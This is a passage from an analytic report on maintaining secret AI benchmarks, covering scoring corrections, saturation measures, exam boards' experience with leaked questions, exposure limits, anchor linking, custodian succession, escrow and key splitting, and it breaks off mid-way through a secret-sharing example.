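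The connection to a closed model can also fail. When Epoch AI ran Grok 4 on Tier 4 in July 2025, 8 of the 48 problems had network errors or timeouts, and Epoch generally counted these as wrong. Gemini 3 Pro lost 3 of the 48 in the same way, even after at least ten retries each. Secrecy can make this worse. For data security, Epoch ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on another company's servers, which had such a high error rate that Epoch scored the model on 100 randomly chosen problems from Tiers 1–3 instead of all 290. This made the standard error about 1.7 times as large.

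### Saturation

Even a test with perfect answers and working software becomes less useful when the top models all do equally well. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this for 60 text-based benchmarks. They take the scores of the best model and the fifth-best, s₁ and s₅, and compare the gap with a measure of sampling error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n )

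saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index falls from near 1 to near 0 as the gap grows relative to the error. Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 or more as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

This count depends heavily on how sampling error is calculated. The usual formula divides by n, the number of items, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate the results. Suppose the best model on the institute's 250 items scores 90% and the fifth-best scores 85%. The index is then 0.83, which is high, but dividing by n would lower it to 0.06, which is low. If the correlation between the two models' item scores is 0.5, as before, the gap is about 2.4 standard errors, so the institute could still tell the two models apart.

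When the researchers replaced √n with n, the order of the benchmarks stayed similar, but only 18% of them stayed in the same band out of five. The finding that nearly half are saturated is therefore much less certain than their ranking by saturation.

The index also cannot distinguish a test that is too easy from one that is too hard. If the top five models scored between 1% and 3% on the 250 items, the index would be 0.85. Akhtar and colleagues recognize this problem and use "stagnation" for models bunched together well below the ceiling. FrontierMath was in roughly that state at launch but later separated models very well.

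Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation in the statistical model. But the raw age trend was weak and not statistically significant. About 43% of the benchmarks released in the previous two years were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. Part of the size effect comes from how the saturation index is calculated, because more questions raise the index for the same gap in scores.

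Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and conclude that hiding the test data does not appear to prevent saturation. However, only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of those four had been saturated, compared with 29 of the 56 public ones, a result at least that extreme would occur by chance about 11% of the time under Fisher's exact test. Comparing the number of saturated benchmarks in each group therefore could not have shown a benefit at the usual 5% level, however large the benefit was.

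Even a much larger study might find little difference, because secrecy does not stop models from improving. The best scores on FrontierMath rose from under 2% in November 2024 to the 98% that OpenAI reports for Tier 4 about two years later. If that progress is real, the test measured it successfully but can measure little further improvement.

A test meant to last ten years needs items that are far too hard for today's models. Their answers are also the hardest to check, and an error in the answer key can go unnoticed until models are good enough for their answers to cast doubt on it. These errors matter most near the top of the scale. If 2% of the keys are wrong, a model that answers every item correctly scores 98%, and a custodian could mistake the remaining items for unsolved ones and wait years for a model to solve them.

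### Correcting the record

When a custodian corrects an item, it also has to decide what to do about the scores it has already published, and the right method depends on what was wrong with the item.

| What was wrong or has changed | How to rescore old models |
|---|---|
| The answer key or scoring program | Mark the stored answers again |
| The wording of the question | Run the models again on the corrected item, or drop it from every score |
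| An item that nobody can repair | Drop it from every score |
| The test conditions, such as a time limit | Run the whole test again, or start a new series of scores |

Epoch AI used the first two methods in January 2026, after finding faults in two Tier 4 problems while testing GPT-5.2 Pro. One fault was in the scoring program, so Epoch regraded the stored answers and gave credit to GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and three settings of GPT-5.2. The other was in the problem's wording. The stored answers were to a different question, so Epoch gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4, and two of them solved it.

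Together, the two problems were worth about four points, more than many published differences between models. Leaving out the weaker models saved money but gave them no chance to gain the point, so their old scores may be up to two points too low. That would slightly exaggerate the progress since then.

A custodian can also bias scores by the way it looks for errors. A developer will complain about a correct answer marked wrong but has little reason to report a wrong answer marked right. If the custodian investigates only complaints, its corrections will nearly always raise scores. It should also check a random sample of the answers it marked correct.

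Changes in test conditions can affect scores as much as corrections. In 2025, GPT-5 scored 25% on Tiers 1–3 under Epoch's usual limit on how much text a model could process, and 29% with ten times that limit. It had reached the old limit on only 3% of the problems, so chance accounts for at least one of the four extra points. Epoch then adopted the higher limit for all models, labelled the new setup version 1.1.0, and retested some recent models.

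Version numbers let readers see which scores they can compare. Epoch AI publishes a dated list of changes and has kept the version 1 page online, marked as old. The accounts institute should attach the version number to every score it publishes, including those in graphs, where people most often combine numbers from different years.

Keeping old models is harder. The institute can store an open-weight model with the software that ran it, but it loses access to a closed model when the owner withdraws it. Even before that, the model's name may refer to an updated version. For closed models, the institute should save every answer in full, not just the marks. The answers need the same protection as the items, because a model often repeats the question while working on it.

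If the old models can no longer be run, the custodian can still compare them with new ones on the items that never changed. FrontierMath has 203 of these, and Epoch could calculate a score on them from the marks it already has. That score would be less precise, with a standard error of 2.8 points at 80% correct, and the unchanged items may be easier than the rest.

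## What have exam boards learned from reusing secret questions?

Organisations that run admissions exams have reused secret questions for decades, and businesses exist to steal them. Two of the exam organisations' failures are unusually well documented, one because it led to a lawsuit and the other because journalists obtained internal papers.

### Twenty-two employees with good memories

The Educational Testing Service (ETS) produces the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate schools in the United States. In November 1993 it introduced a computer version that gave harder questions after right answers and easier ones after wrong answers. People could take it almost any day of the year, so ETS could not write new questions for every sitting. Instead, the software drew questions from a pool.

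In May 1994 ETS told a New York State Senate committee that it used many pools of questions at once. But it used only one pool until the start of October 1994, when it switched to a second, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland in *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd* (1997). *ETS and Test Cheating*, published by FairTest, a group critical of standardised testing, quotes ETS test developers who worried, a year before the launch, that people would memorise parts of the pool and combine what they knew.

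Kaplan, the largest test-preparation company, had four employees take the exam in August 1994 and another 18 take it between late October and early December. The later group all got questions from the second pool. Kaplan compiled about 200 questions from their memories and showed them to ETS. The Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994) reported Kaplan's claim to have 70% to 80% of the questions on the test. If both figures are right, the pool held only 250 to 290 questions, about as many as the accounts test.

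ETS suspended the computer test for the last week of December and offered it on fewer days until the following August. It began rotating question pools and wrote new ones faster. It also sued Kaplan. The judge dismissed the contract and fraud claims, for which ETS had not asked for damages, but left the copyright claim for trial. He thought Kaplan would have done nothing wrong by simply reporting the weakness, but it had also run a publicity campaign against the test, perhaps to gain time to develop its own course for computerised exams. The case never reached trial. *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions* (Viadero, 1998) reports that Kaplan paid $150,000 and promised not to memorise and reproduce ETS questions again.

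The judge also doubted that the confidentiality statements were binding, because test takers first saw them on the day of the exam, when it was too late to get a refund. The accounts institute should therefore have each developer sign its terms before sending them any items. It could also pay people to attack its security rather than wait for a company with a grudge to do it.

### How much of a pool a few people can see

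Suppose that each person gets L questions drawn at random from a pool of N. The chance that one person misses a particular question is 1 − L/N, and the chance that m people all miss it is that number multiplied by itself m times. On average, the share of the pool that at least one of them sees is therefore

coverage = 1 − (1 − L/N)^m

With 60 questions per person:

| Questions in the pool | People | Share of the pool they see |
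|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 12% |
| 500 | 6 | 54% |
| 500 | 22 | 94% |
| 5,000 | 22 | 23% |
| 5,000 | 230 | 94% |

If each of the 22 people remembers only half of their 60 questions, they still collect 74% of the smaller pool. If the pool is ten times larger, thieves need about ten times as many people. One person can also take the test several times. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Ass'n of Am. Med. Colls. v. Mikaelian* summarises a 1983 case in which the owner of a preparation company had taken the medical college admission test eight times. Up to half of the test's questions appeared in more than one version.

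Adaptive software tends to pick the questions that best measure a person's level rather than choosing at random, so it uses some questions far more often than others. A team of memorisers therefore sees less of the pool than the formula predicts, but the questions it sees are the ones the next test taker is most likely to get.

An AI benchmark usually sends every item to every model, so L equals N and a single recorded run exposes the whole test. The institute would do better to send a developer the same 60 of its 250 items every time. If it drew a random 60 for each model instead, a developer that submitted 20 models over ten years would receive more than 99% of the items.

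Sending a company the same 60 items every time is the opposite of what exam boards do. *Defining Item Compromise* (Zara, 2006) describes programs that record which items a person has received and "turn off" those items if the person retakes the test. Exam boards worry about what a returning test taker remembers, whereas the institute worries about how many items the company has on file, and sending new ones would only add to them. Reusing a fixed 60 would also leave the institute with 190 items that the company had never received, which it could use if a score looked suspicious. However, scores would be less precise, with a standard error of 5.2 points for a score of 80% on 60 items. Different developers would also face different questions, so the institute would have to correct for any difference in difficulty.

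### The SAT's leaked forms

The College Board, a nonprofit, owns the SAT, which many American universities use in admissions. For years it gave versions of the test (forms) in the United States and later reused all or part of them overseas. In March 2016 the news agency Reuters published an investigation of this practice, which appears in Coconuts' *Students who took SATs in Hong Kong had seen questions before*. Cram schools in China and South Korea collected questions from American sittings, using secretly taken photographs, memory and online forums, and turned them into booklets of answers. One student who had used such a booklet said he already knew about half the answers in the reading section when he took the SAT in Hong Kong.

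An internal College Board presentation from June 2013 listed 18 SAT forms in stock and described nine as at least partly compromised. Five of those nine were due for use outside the United States in the coming school year. The College Board confirmed that it had kept using material from at least some of the nine, but only in countries where it had not found the questions circulating. This was weak protection because, according to the presentation, Asian students often travel abroad to take the SAT.

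The College Board reused forms because repeated questions help it keep scores comparable, and because a new form takes up to 30 months to produce and costs about $1 million. A spokesman said that using every form only once might more than double the fee.

Two College Board executives described how the organization responds to a leak in a letter to Reuters (College Board, 2016). If there is time, it replaces the test form in the affected places. If the exam is close and few people seem to have the questions, it may go ahead and use statistics to look for cheats afterwards. If the leak has spread widely, it cancels the exam. In January 2016 it cancelled the exam in China and Macau because it could not deliver another form in time. It did not cancel in Hong Kong, which was using a different form.

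These rules are sensible, but the letter is less convincing about why the College Board cut the number of exam dates in South Korea, Egypt and Saudi Arabia in 2013 but not in China. It says there was no evidence of theft in China, although the presentation attributed four of the compromised forms to a Chinese website. Reuters estimated that fewer dates in China would have cost $1.2 million to $1.5 million in a year. An AI custodian faces a similar temptation to accept a security risk when a developer wants to store the test prompts and readers are waiting for the new model's score.

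Reuse continued after the investigation. THE Journal's *College Board Tightens SAT Security But Continues Using Old U.S. Tests Overseas* reports that parts of the January 2017 exam in Asia had appeared in the United States in June 2016. The College Board then cut overseas test dates from six a year to four, but did not promise to stop reusing exams. It has since moved the SAT to computers and gives each student a different selection of questions. Even so, The New York Times' *Students Are Finding New Ways to Cheat on the SAT* (2026) reports that apparent copies of recent questions are on social media and websites based mainly in China.

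The LSAT, the law school admission test, became vulnerable when people could take it at home. Bloomberg Law's *Wake Up Call* (2025) describes groups that hire people to take the test, memorise the questions and resell them. Some services charge $8,000 or more for a nearly perfect score. The test's owner stopped online testing in mainland China after October 2025, as Krinsky announced in *Temporarily Suspending Online LSAT Testing in Mainland China*. According to the ABA Journal, the owner is now moving the exam back to test centres. An AI custodian can similarly run tests on its own machines only for open-weight models.

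### Exposed or compromised

The College Board called a form compromised if any of it had leaked. Zara calls an item compromised only if its performance has changed, usually by becoming easier, and there is reason to think that distribution or overuse caused the change. Zara separates this from an item's exposure, which is how often it has been given, and to whom. A question about HIV was much easier in 2006 than in 1983, but only because people had learned more about HIV, so it was not compromised in Zara's sense.

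Zara argues that the number of times a question has been shown is a poor measure of whether it has been compromised. Hundreds of thousands of people might see a question without compromising it, but showing it once to the wrong person can ruin it. He also distinguishes a compromised question from a compromised test, because one leaked question among many may barely affect anyone's score.

By this definition, ARC Prize's semi-private tasks are exposed, since many companies' servers have received them, but they are not necessarily compromised. An exam board can wait for evidence of compromise because thousands of people answer each question, but the accounts institute might test only a dozen models a year. It could publish inflated scores for years before it had enough evidence against a question, so it should retire questions after a set amount of exposure, even though that is a crude measure.

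### Limiting how often a question appears

The best-known way to limit exposure in an adaptive test is the Sympson–Hetter method, named after the two researchers who proposed it in 1985:

1. The exam board simulates thousands of test takers and records how often the software selects each item.
2. It sets a maximum exposure rate, such as 20% of test takers.
3. For each item above the maximum, it divides the maximum by the selection rate. For an item that the software selects for 50% of people, this gives 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. All other items get 1.
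4. It repeats the simulation with these numbers, because holding back popular items makes the software select others more often. It adjusts the numbers until every item is within the limit.
5. In the real exam, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1 each time it selects an item. If the number is below the item's own, the person sees the item. Otherwise the software tries the next-best one.

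Choe, Chang and Zhang note that this method cannot make the software use neglected items more often. Other methods force the software to draw on different parts of the pool in turn.

Any limit on exposure also sets a minimum size for the pool. The exposure rates of all the items must add up to the number of questions each person answers, so a test of L questions with a maximum rate of r needs at least L/r items. For the computerised SAT, College Board's *Digital SAT Suite of Assessments Technical Manual* (2024) gives a target rate of at most 5%. Each student answers 90 scored questions, so the College Board needs at least 1,800 items. If the accounts institute wanted each model to answer 250 items and at most 5% of models to see any given item, it would need at least 5,000. At about $4,000 an item, as for the annotated legal contracts, the pool would cost about $20 million.

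The College Board produces enough questions by writing templates. Experts write one question and mark the details that can change, such as the numbers in a mathematics problem. Software then generates several versions. The College Board tries some versions on students and uses the template only if they are almost equally difficult.

This probably works less well against AI models, since those in *CleanScore* did better even on paraphrases of leaked questions. Those paraphrases kept the original answers, whereas a new version of an accounts page could have its error on a different line, so the leak might help a model less. But a model that had learned where the accountants tend to hide errors would still have an advantage.

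### Rotation, backups and trial questions

Rotating several pools helps only if they have few items in common. If an exam board changed the pool every day and never repeated an item, nobody could benefit from yesterday's questions, but Zara says no program has enough items for this. In practice the pools overlap, so the board has to balance their size, how many items they share and how soon people may retake the test.

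Boards also keep unused forms to replace any that leak, as MLCommons does with a hidden set of AILuminate prompts. But forms can leak from storage. The College Board's 2013 presentation listed two mathematics subject tests that had leaked, at least in part, before anyone had taken them. THE Journal's *Massive Breach Exposes Hundreds of Questions for Future SAT Exams* (2016) reports that in 2016 someone gave Reuters 21 reading passages and about 160 mathematics problems intended for future SATs. The accounts institute should therefore store its 50 reserve items apart from the other 250 and give different people access to each set.

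Replacement questions need a trial before they count. Eight of the 98 questions on the computerised SAT are unscored trial questions, and students cannot tell which. At least 1,000 students answer each trial question, so the College Board knows how hard it is before using it for scores. For security, only students in the United States get these questions.

The institute can run open-weight models on its own computer to try out new items without exposing them. It should not hide trial items among the scored ones when it tests a closed model, because the developer could record the trial items before they have counted towards any score.

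### Questions that become too easy

When more people get a question right than before, either the question has leaked or the people are better. A board separates the two by using each person's other answers to estimate their ability and hence their chance of getting this question right. If those chances are p₁, p₂ and so on, it can calculate

z = (correct answers − sum of the p's) / √(sum of p(1 − p))

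A z above about 3 would rarely happen by chance. Suppose each person has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly. The first 160 people give 96 right answers, as expected, but then the question leaks and 36 of the next 40 get it right. Over all 200 people, 132 answers are right against an expected 120, so z is only 1.7. Over the last 40 alone, 36 are right against an expected 24, so z is 3.9. The board should therefore look only at recent answers.

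Choe and colleagues describe how to combine this with response times, since people who already know an answer tend to respond unusually fast. They also show why a flagged item should be investigated before it is judged compromised. If 5.5% of items are compromised, and the method catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the others, only about half of the flagged items would be compromised.

The method works less well for AI tests, partly because the institute would need more than three years to test 40 models at a dozen a year. Also, while a student who has seen a few leaked questions does surprisingly well on just those, a developer that has recorded a whole run may improve its model on all 250 items. The model's estimated ability then rises with its score, so no item looks too easy. The institute would have to estimate the model's ability from something else, such as items the developer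 had never received.

### Telling a harder test from weaker test takers

The institute plans to replace 100 of its 250 working items in the fifth year and keep the other 150 as anchors. Suppose that in the fifth year most closed developers insist on storing its questions, so it tests only open-weight models. Average scores fall:

| | First-year models | Fifth-year models |
|---|---|---|
| 150 anchor items | 70% | 64% |
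| The other 100 items | 70% on the old ones | 60% on the new ones |

The scores on the other 100 items are ten points lower, but the two groups answered different questions. On the anchors, which both groups answered, the newer models did six points worse. Weaker models therefore explain six of the ten points, and harder items explain the other four. The institute adds four points to scores on the new items to put them on the old scale. (Exam boards usually do this in log-odds or with a fuller statistical model, because a point means more near 0% or 100% than in the middle.)

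If the anchors had leaked and the newer models had scored 70% on them, the institute would have seen no sign that those models were weaker. It would have added ten points instead of four, making every later score on the new items six points too high. If it wrote a third version in the eighth year and linked it to the second, scores on that version would also be six points too high, even if none of the leaked items were still in use.

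One leaked anchor does less damage than a leak of the whole set. If models that would have scored 64% on it now always get it right, the average over 20 anchors rises by 1.8 points, and the average over 150 by about a quarter of a point. A board can often find the leaked anchor because its result has changed far more than the others have. The College Board checks its anchors before using them to place new questions on the scale. But if all the anchors leak together, none stands out.

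In *Potential Impact of Item Parameter Drift Due to Practice and Curriculum Change*, Han and Guo (2011) simulated an adaptive test in which only some test takers had seen the exposed items, and found that the short-term effect on the difficulty estimates was very limited. The effect might be larger on an AI test, because one developer could supply a large share of the models.

AI custodians have one advantage over exam boards. A student learns and forgets between two exams, but a stored open-weight model stays the same. As with a twin test, the institute can take ten models that are older than any leak and run them on both the old and new items. If they average 50% on the 100 old items and 46% on the 100 new ones, the new items are four points harder for those models. This comparison needs no anchors. But models from the first year may eventually be too weak to solve any of the new items,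 so the institute should store a few new models each year.

### Fifty years of the same questions

Since the early 1970s, the US government has tested samples of children in reading and mathematics with the long-term trend test of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which consists largely of repeated questions. In 2022, nine-year-olds scored five points lower in reading and seven lower in mathematics than in 2020. The test had barely changed, so the government could attribute those falls to the children rather than to different questions.

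NAEP's staff learned this caution from a mistake. Between 1984 and 1986, the reading scores of 9- and 17-year-olds fell implausibly far. ETS, which ran the test, had changed the order of the questions, their timing and the other subjects included in the same booklets. In 1988 it gave the old and new booklets to comparable random groups and found that these changes explained much of the fall. Albert Beaton, who led the investigation, concluded, "When measuring change, do not change the measure."

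When NAEP had to replace outdated questions in 2004, it gave the old and new versions to separate random samples of students in the same year. This let it measure the effect of the changes and continue the series. The institute can likewise give both versions to its stored models whenever it changes its items, prompts or time limits.

However, NAEP has never faced organized theft of its questions. Nobody gains much by stealing them, because NAEP gives no scores to individual children, who each answer only a small part of the test. AI companies have more reason to cheat because they advertise their scores. A custodian that wanted only a record of progress could copy NAEP and publish just the average score of the five best models each year, without naming them. Developers would then have little reason to cheat, but the results wouldn't help readers choose a model.

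### Releasing used questions

In 1979 New York passed a law requiring companies to release admissions test questions and answers soon after reporting the scores. One argument for releasing questions is that outsiders can find mistakes. Students taking the 1980 PSAT, a practice version of the SAT, had to work out how many faces remained exposed after two pyramids were glued together. The official answer was seven. A Florida student, Daniel Lowen, showed that the correct answer was five, because two pairs of faces lined up to form single flat surfaces. After checking his argument, ETS raised about 240,000 scores.

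FairTest also argues that everyone should have equal access to old questions, because cram schools sell used forms to those who can pay even when the College Board keeps them secret. Kaplan asked ETS to publish its adaptive GRE questions at least twice a year, although it had an obvious interest in getting them for free.

Test owners fought the law by claiming copyright. In 1990 a federal judge barred New York from enforcing the disclosure rule against the owner of the medical college admission test, Education Week (1990) reported. An appeals court overturned that decision the following year and sent the copyright question back for trial. The College Board and other test owners then won a preliminary order against the law, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of New York described in *College Entrance Examination Bd. v. Pataki* (1995). Even so, New York later extended some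 of its disclosure rules to adaptive tests, according to FairTest.

A board that releases every question has no anchors left, so it has to link its forms another way. The accounts institute could keep its 150 anchors and release the 100 questions it retires in the fifth year. It should choose those 100 at random. If outsiders found errors in five of them, about 5% of the remaining questions would probably have errors too. If the institute chose the questions itself, it could release only its best work, and the error rate would be a poor guide to the rest.

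Before the March 2016 SAT, the College Board identified people who seemed to be taking the exam for reasons other than university admission. It moved them to the May exam, whose questions it was going to release anyway. Similarly, if a company insists on keeping the prompts for 30 days, the institute could test its model on the 100 items due to be published soon and save the anchors for companies with better terms. The comparison would be rougher, but the company would only be storing questions that were about to become public.

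### AI tests that change their questions

ARC Prize replaces ARC-AGI with a new version when models get too good at it, and reports a separate score for each version. This protects the test from old leaks, but scores can't be compared directly over time, because 90% on one version does not mean the same as 90% on another. ARC Prize has run many of the same models on more than one version, and those results could in principle link the scores. But Claude Fable 5.2 scored above 93% on all three versions, and scores that high give little evidence of which version is harder.

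LiveBench, a public benchmark that began in 2024, changes more gradually. Its makers regularly replace some of the questions with new ones based on recent material, such as mathematics competitions and news articles, and delay publishing the newest ones. A new model is therefore less likely to have trained on the questions. But scores from two releases can be compared directly only if the same models have taken both.

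Epoch AI's Capabilities Index links tests through the models that have taken them. It combines results from dozens of benchmarks and assumes that a model's score on each one follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Two benchmarks don't need to share any questions, as long as enough models have been tested on both or other benchmarks connect them. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so it can continue the series by adding a new benchmark when an old one saturates.

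A contaminated benchmark does the same damage to this index as a leaked anchor does to an exam. It makes some models look more capable than they are and the benchmark look easier than it is. One contaminated benchmark among dozens has little effect, but if many were contaminated at once, the result would look like progress. The index also gives each model a single score, although a model can be excellent at mathematics and poor at checking accounts. The institute could run some of the models in Epoch's index on its own items and compare the results. If a developer's later models improved much faster on the accounts test than on everything else, the institute would have a reason to look for a leak, although the developer might just have worked on accounting.

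## What happens when the custodian disappears?

ETS and the College Board charge test takers fees, so they can pay people to look after secret questions for decades. Most AI tests have no fee income and depend on a few researchers, a grant or a company's goodwill. If the accounts institute closed in its sixth year, its questions might survive only on a disk that nobody could unlock, or a liquidator might sell them to an AI company.

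### Staff leave and grants end

PASCAL VOC was a yearly contest in which programs had to recognise objects such as cats, buses and potted plants in photographs. According to *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Homepage*, the organisers have kept the correct labels for the test photographs secret since 2008. Researchers run their programs on the photographs and upload the results to a server, which compares them with the hidden labels.

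The contest ended in 2012, the year its key organiser, Mark Everingham, died. The other organisers promised to keep the server running, and *Weakly Supervised Segmentation as Semantic-Based Regularization* (2026) includes scores from it, so the test has outlived the contest by about 14 years. The server has probably lasted partly because it only compares uploaded results with a fixed list of labels, which costs little. The accounts test would be harder to keep going because somebody has to run every new model and pay for it.

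CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, needs more money. NIH's grant record, *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, lists $638,990 for 2024 from a US government grant that ran from 2012 to 31 May 2025. CASP nevertheless asked laboratories to supply proteins for another round, in its *17th Community Wide Experiment*. It uses new proteins each time, so missing a round would not have destroyed a stock of secret items. A gap of the same length would put the accounts institute at greater risk, because its 150 anchors are useful only if someone keeps them secret throughout.

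### Companies change course

Papers with Code was a website that collected results from machine-learning papers and showed the best published score on each benchmark. According to Coursera, one of the site's creators said it had 1,500 leaderboards. Meta owned the site and closed it in July 2025, according to Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026), which promotes Codesota as a successor.

Most of the information in the leaderboards survived after they disappeared. Codesota's *Papers with Code · API* (2026) points to a final public copy of the data on GitHub, under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. Volunteers have used the archived data to build a new site, Papers With Code 2. Niels Rogge of Hugging Face is working on another site, with AI agents that read new papers and compile leaderboards for him to check.

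In 2025, Hugging Face retired its Open LLM Leaderboard, where it had run openly released models on public tests and ranked them. The *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* still has about 7,000 datasets from the first version. Users can no longer submit new models for ranking, but anyone with enough computing power can run the same tests.

Outsiders could not rescue a private set in this way, because they would have neither a copy of the items nor permission to use them. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) announced in *Leaderboards* that it would archive its leaderboard site in mid-May 2025, showing past results but accepting no new submissions. If only Ai2 held a test's answers, researchers would have no way to add new scores.

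### Servers close

Many custodians keep their hidden answers on someone else's server. Researchers ran scientific contests on the website CodaLab for 13 years. Letournel (2026) announced in *Migration from Codalab to Codabench production server* that the site had stopped processing submissions on 20 January. Organisers can move their contests to a newer site, Codabench, which accepts the same file packages.

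CodaLab closed considerately. Its staff announced the plan about a year ahead and left the old contests online to read and download. The organisers of MOSE, a test of tracking objects in video, moved it in time, and CodaLab's *MOSE* (2023) page gives the new address. But each organiser had to arrange the move. If a doctoral student set up a test in 2018 and has since left research, there may be nobody to do it. The hidden answers still exist, but nobody who can run the test is looking after it.

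Downloads from a closed server are also a security risk, because a contest's package of files normally includes the answers the server uses for marking. An organiser should check who can download the package.

MOTChallenge, another group of video tests, has stopped supporting its own platform and now also sends users to Codabench. Codabench looks healthy, and it reports that it was processing more than 1,000 submissions a day by December 2025. But if it closed, many hidden tests would need a new host at the same time.

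### How escrow works

Software companies deal with this problem through escrow, which means depositing something with a third party that may release it only under stated conditions. A hospital that depends on a small company's program can require the company to deposit the source code with an escrow agent, who checks that the deposit is complete, ideally by building a working program from it. If the company goes bankrupt or stops supporting the program, the agent gives the code to the hospital, which can then maintain its own copy.

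Academic publishers have an archive called CLOCKSS, which libraries and publishers govern together so that online journals do not vanish. It works in five steps:

1. **Deposit.** A publisher signs an agreement that sets out its rights, duties and fees. CLOCKSS then copies the journals from the publisher's website or receives the files directly.
2. **Storage.** Twelve libraries around the world hold copies. CLOCKSS keeps these under separate administrative control, so one careless or dishonest administrator cannot damage them all. No outside reader can open them.
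3. **Checking.** The servers continually compare their copies and repair any that differ, without trusting one another, as Ingenta's *The CLOCKSS Archive* describes.
4. **Trigger.** If a journal is no longer available from any provider on the web, the board can vote to release it. CLOCKSS's *Access Policy* requires at least 75% of the board's members to vote in favour and no more than two to vote against.
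5. **Release.** Staff extract the files, verify them, leave out any articles that the publisher had withdrawn, and send the rest to two universities, which put them online for everyone.

The publisher chooses an open licence for the released journal. If it does not reply within 30 days, the board chooses one, so a defunct company cannot block the release by not replying. Without the publisher's consent, a journal can be released only after it has been unavailable for six months. CLOCKSS's *Extracting Triggered Content* puts the technical work at two to four weeks.

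The CLOCKSS archive has rarely had to release anything. CLOCKSS (2022) counted 66 released journals out of more than 35,000, or fewer than one in 500, and the archive now lists 82 released titles. With 829 participating publishers and support from 300 libraries, it can afford to keep so much material that may never be needed. The custodian of a single test would have to pay for its own escrow unless it shared an archive with other custodians.

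The released journals are good evidence that escrow works when the owner cooperates, but weaker evidence that it would work in a dispute, because every release before CLOCKSS wrote its procedure had been at the publisher's request. A board might find it much harder to decide to take a secret test away from an unwilling custodian.

### Releasing a test without ruining it

When CLOCKSS releases a journal, anyone can read it, but publishing the accounts items would end the test. The institute's agreement should therefore name a successor to receive them, and a second in case the first has closed or is no longer suitable. The successor could publish items as it retires them. Questions about making pathogens would need a different rule, under which the escrow agent destroys them if no approved successor exists.

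The copies also need encryption because the test, unlike a journal, is secret, and twelve readable copies would give a thief twelve chances to steal it. The servers could still compare encrypted copies, because they can tell whether two files are identical without reading them. The institute would have to re-encrypt the copies if the encryption became too weak.

A secret test is never on the web, so people can't notice its disappearance there as they would a journal's. TIB describes a more suitable trigger, which a preservation network for journals uses. If a journal's manager reports that it has closed, or if new deposits stop arriving for some time, the network's staff contact the journal to confirm its status. The accounts institute could promise a deposit every January. If none arrived by April, the escrow agent would write to the director, the board and the main funder, and start the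 transfer if nobody answered within 60 days.

The institute should add a trigger for a change of ownership. If an AI developer bought the institute, a company with a stake in the scores would control the items, even if the office stayed open and the deposits kept arriving.

CLOCKSS's voting rule would also need to change for a test escrow. Its board represents 12 libraries and 12 publishers. A release needs 18 votes in favour, and any three members can block it. This protects publishers from losing control of journals they still sell. If the escrow's board included AI developers, three of them could stop a failing custodian from handing over a test on which their models did badly.

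### What to deposit besides the items

With only the 300 pages and their answer key, a successor could start a new test but could not reliably continue the old one. It would also need these:

| Deposit | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The scoring code, prompts and model settings | The successor's scores differ from the old ones although the models are equally good |
| A virtual computer with all the software the tasks need | Some tasks no longer run |
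| Old models' full answers, and the weights of open models | The successor cannot rescore old models after correcting an item, or run them on new ones |
| A record of which company received which items, when, and on what storage terms | The successor treats an exposed item as secret |
| The list of anchors and all corrections | The successor replaces an anchor or brings back an old error |
| Contracts and licences | The successor has the files but no right to use them |

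The exposure record is the easiest of these to neglect, because the institute's staff may remember that a certain company insisted on keeping its prompts and never write it down. Once those people leave, nobody can reconstruct the record from the items. A successor without the record would have to assume that every company had seen everything.

A successor may be unable to use deposited items if it lacks the legal rights to them. The accountants should transfer their copyright to the institute on terms that let it pass the items on. Developers' promises not to store or train on the items should extend to any successor, or they might lapse when the institute closes. FrontierMath would be harder to protect, because OpenAI owns the problems. Epoch would presumably need OpenAI's permission to make a readable deposit, and a successor might have to ask OpenAI for the right to test OpenAI's competitors.

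If the custodian goes bankrupt, a liquidator usually has to raise as much money as possible for the creditors, and an AI developer might offer the most for a well-known test. Some countries also restrict contract terms that take effect only when a company becomes insolvent. It is therefore safer to give the successor a licence on the day of the deposit and postpone only its access to the items.

The institute should rehearse the handover. CLOCKSS detects changes to stored files by verifying checksums, short codes calculated from each file's contents, but this won't detect a password or a piece of software that someone forgot to include. To find such omissions, a person who has never run the test should set it up on an offline computer using only the deposit and its instructions. They can first mark an old model's stored answers. If the institute recorded 178 correct answers out of 250, the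 rehearsal should give exactly 178. They can then run a stored open-weight model, whose score may differ by an item or two on a new computer.

A full rehearsal lets one more person see the items. After the fifth year, the institute could rehearse with the 100 retired items instead, which are no longer secret but need the same software.

### Splitting the key

Once the test items are encrypted, the key must be kept safe. If only the director has it, the test can become unrecoverable if the director dies in a car accident, or be stolen if the director takes a bribe. Under threshold custody, several holders each receive a share of the key, and a set number of them must combine their shares to recover it.

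The usual method is secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The simplest version uses the fact that two points determine a straight line while one point does not. Here any two of three holders can recover a key, which is the number 7:

1. The institute does all its sums with remainders after division by 11, so 13 becomes 2 and 16 becomes 5.
2. It draws a random number from 0 to 10, say 3. The key and this number define the line 7 + 3x.
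3. Holder 1 receives the value at x = 1, which is 10. Holder 2 receives the value at x = 2, which is 13 and becomes 2. Holder 3 receives the value at x = 3, which is 16 and becomes 5.
4. The institute deletes the key and the random number.
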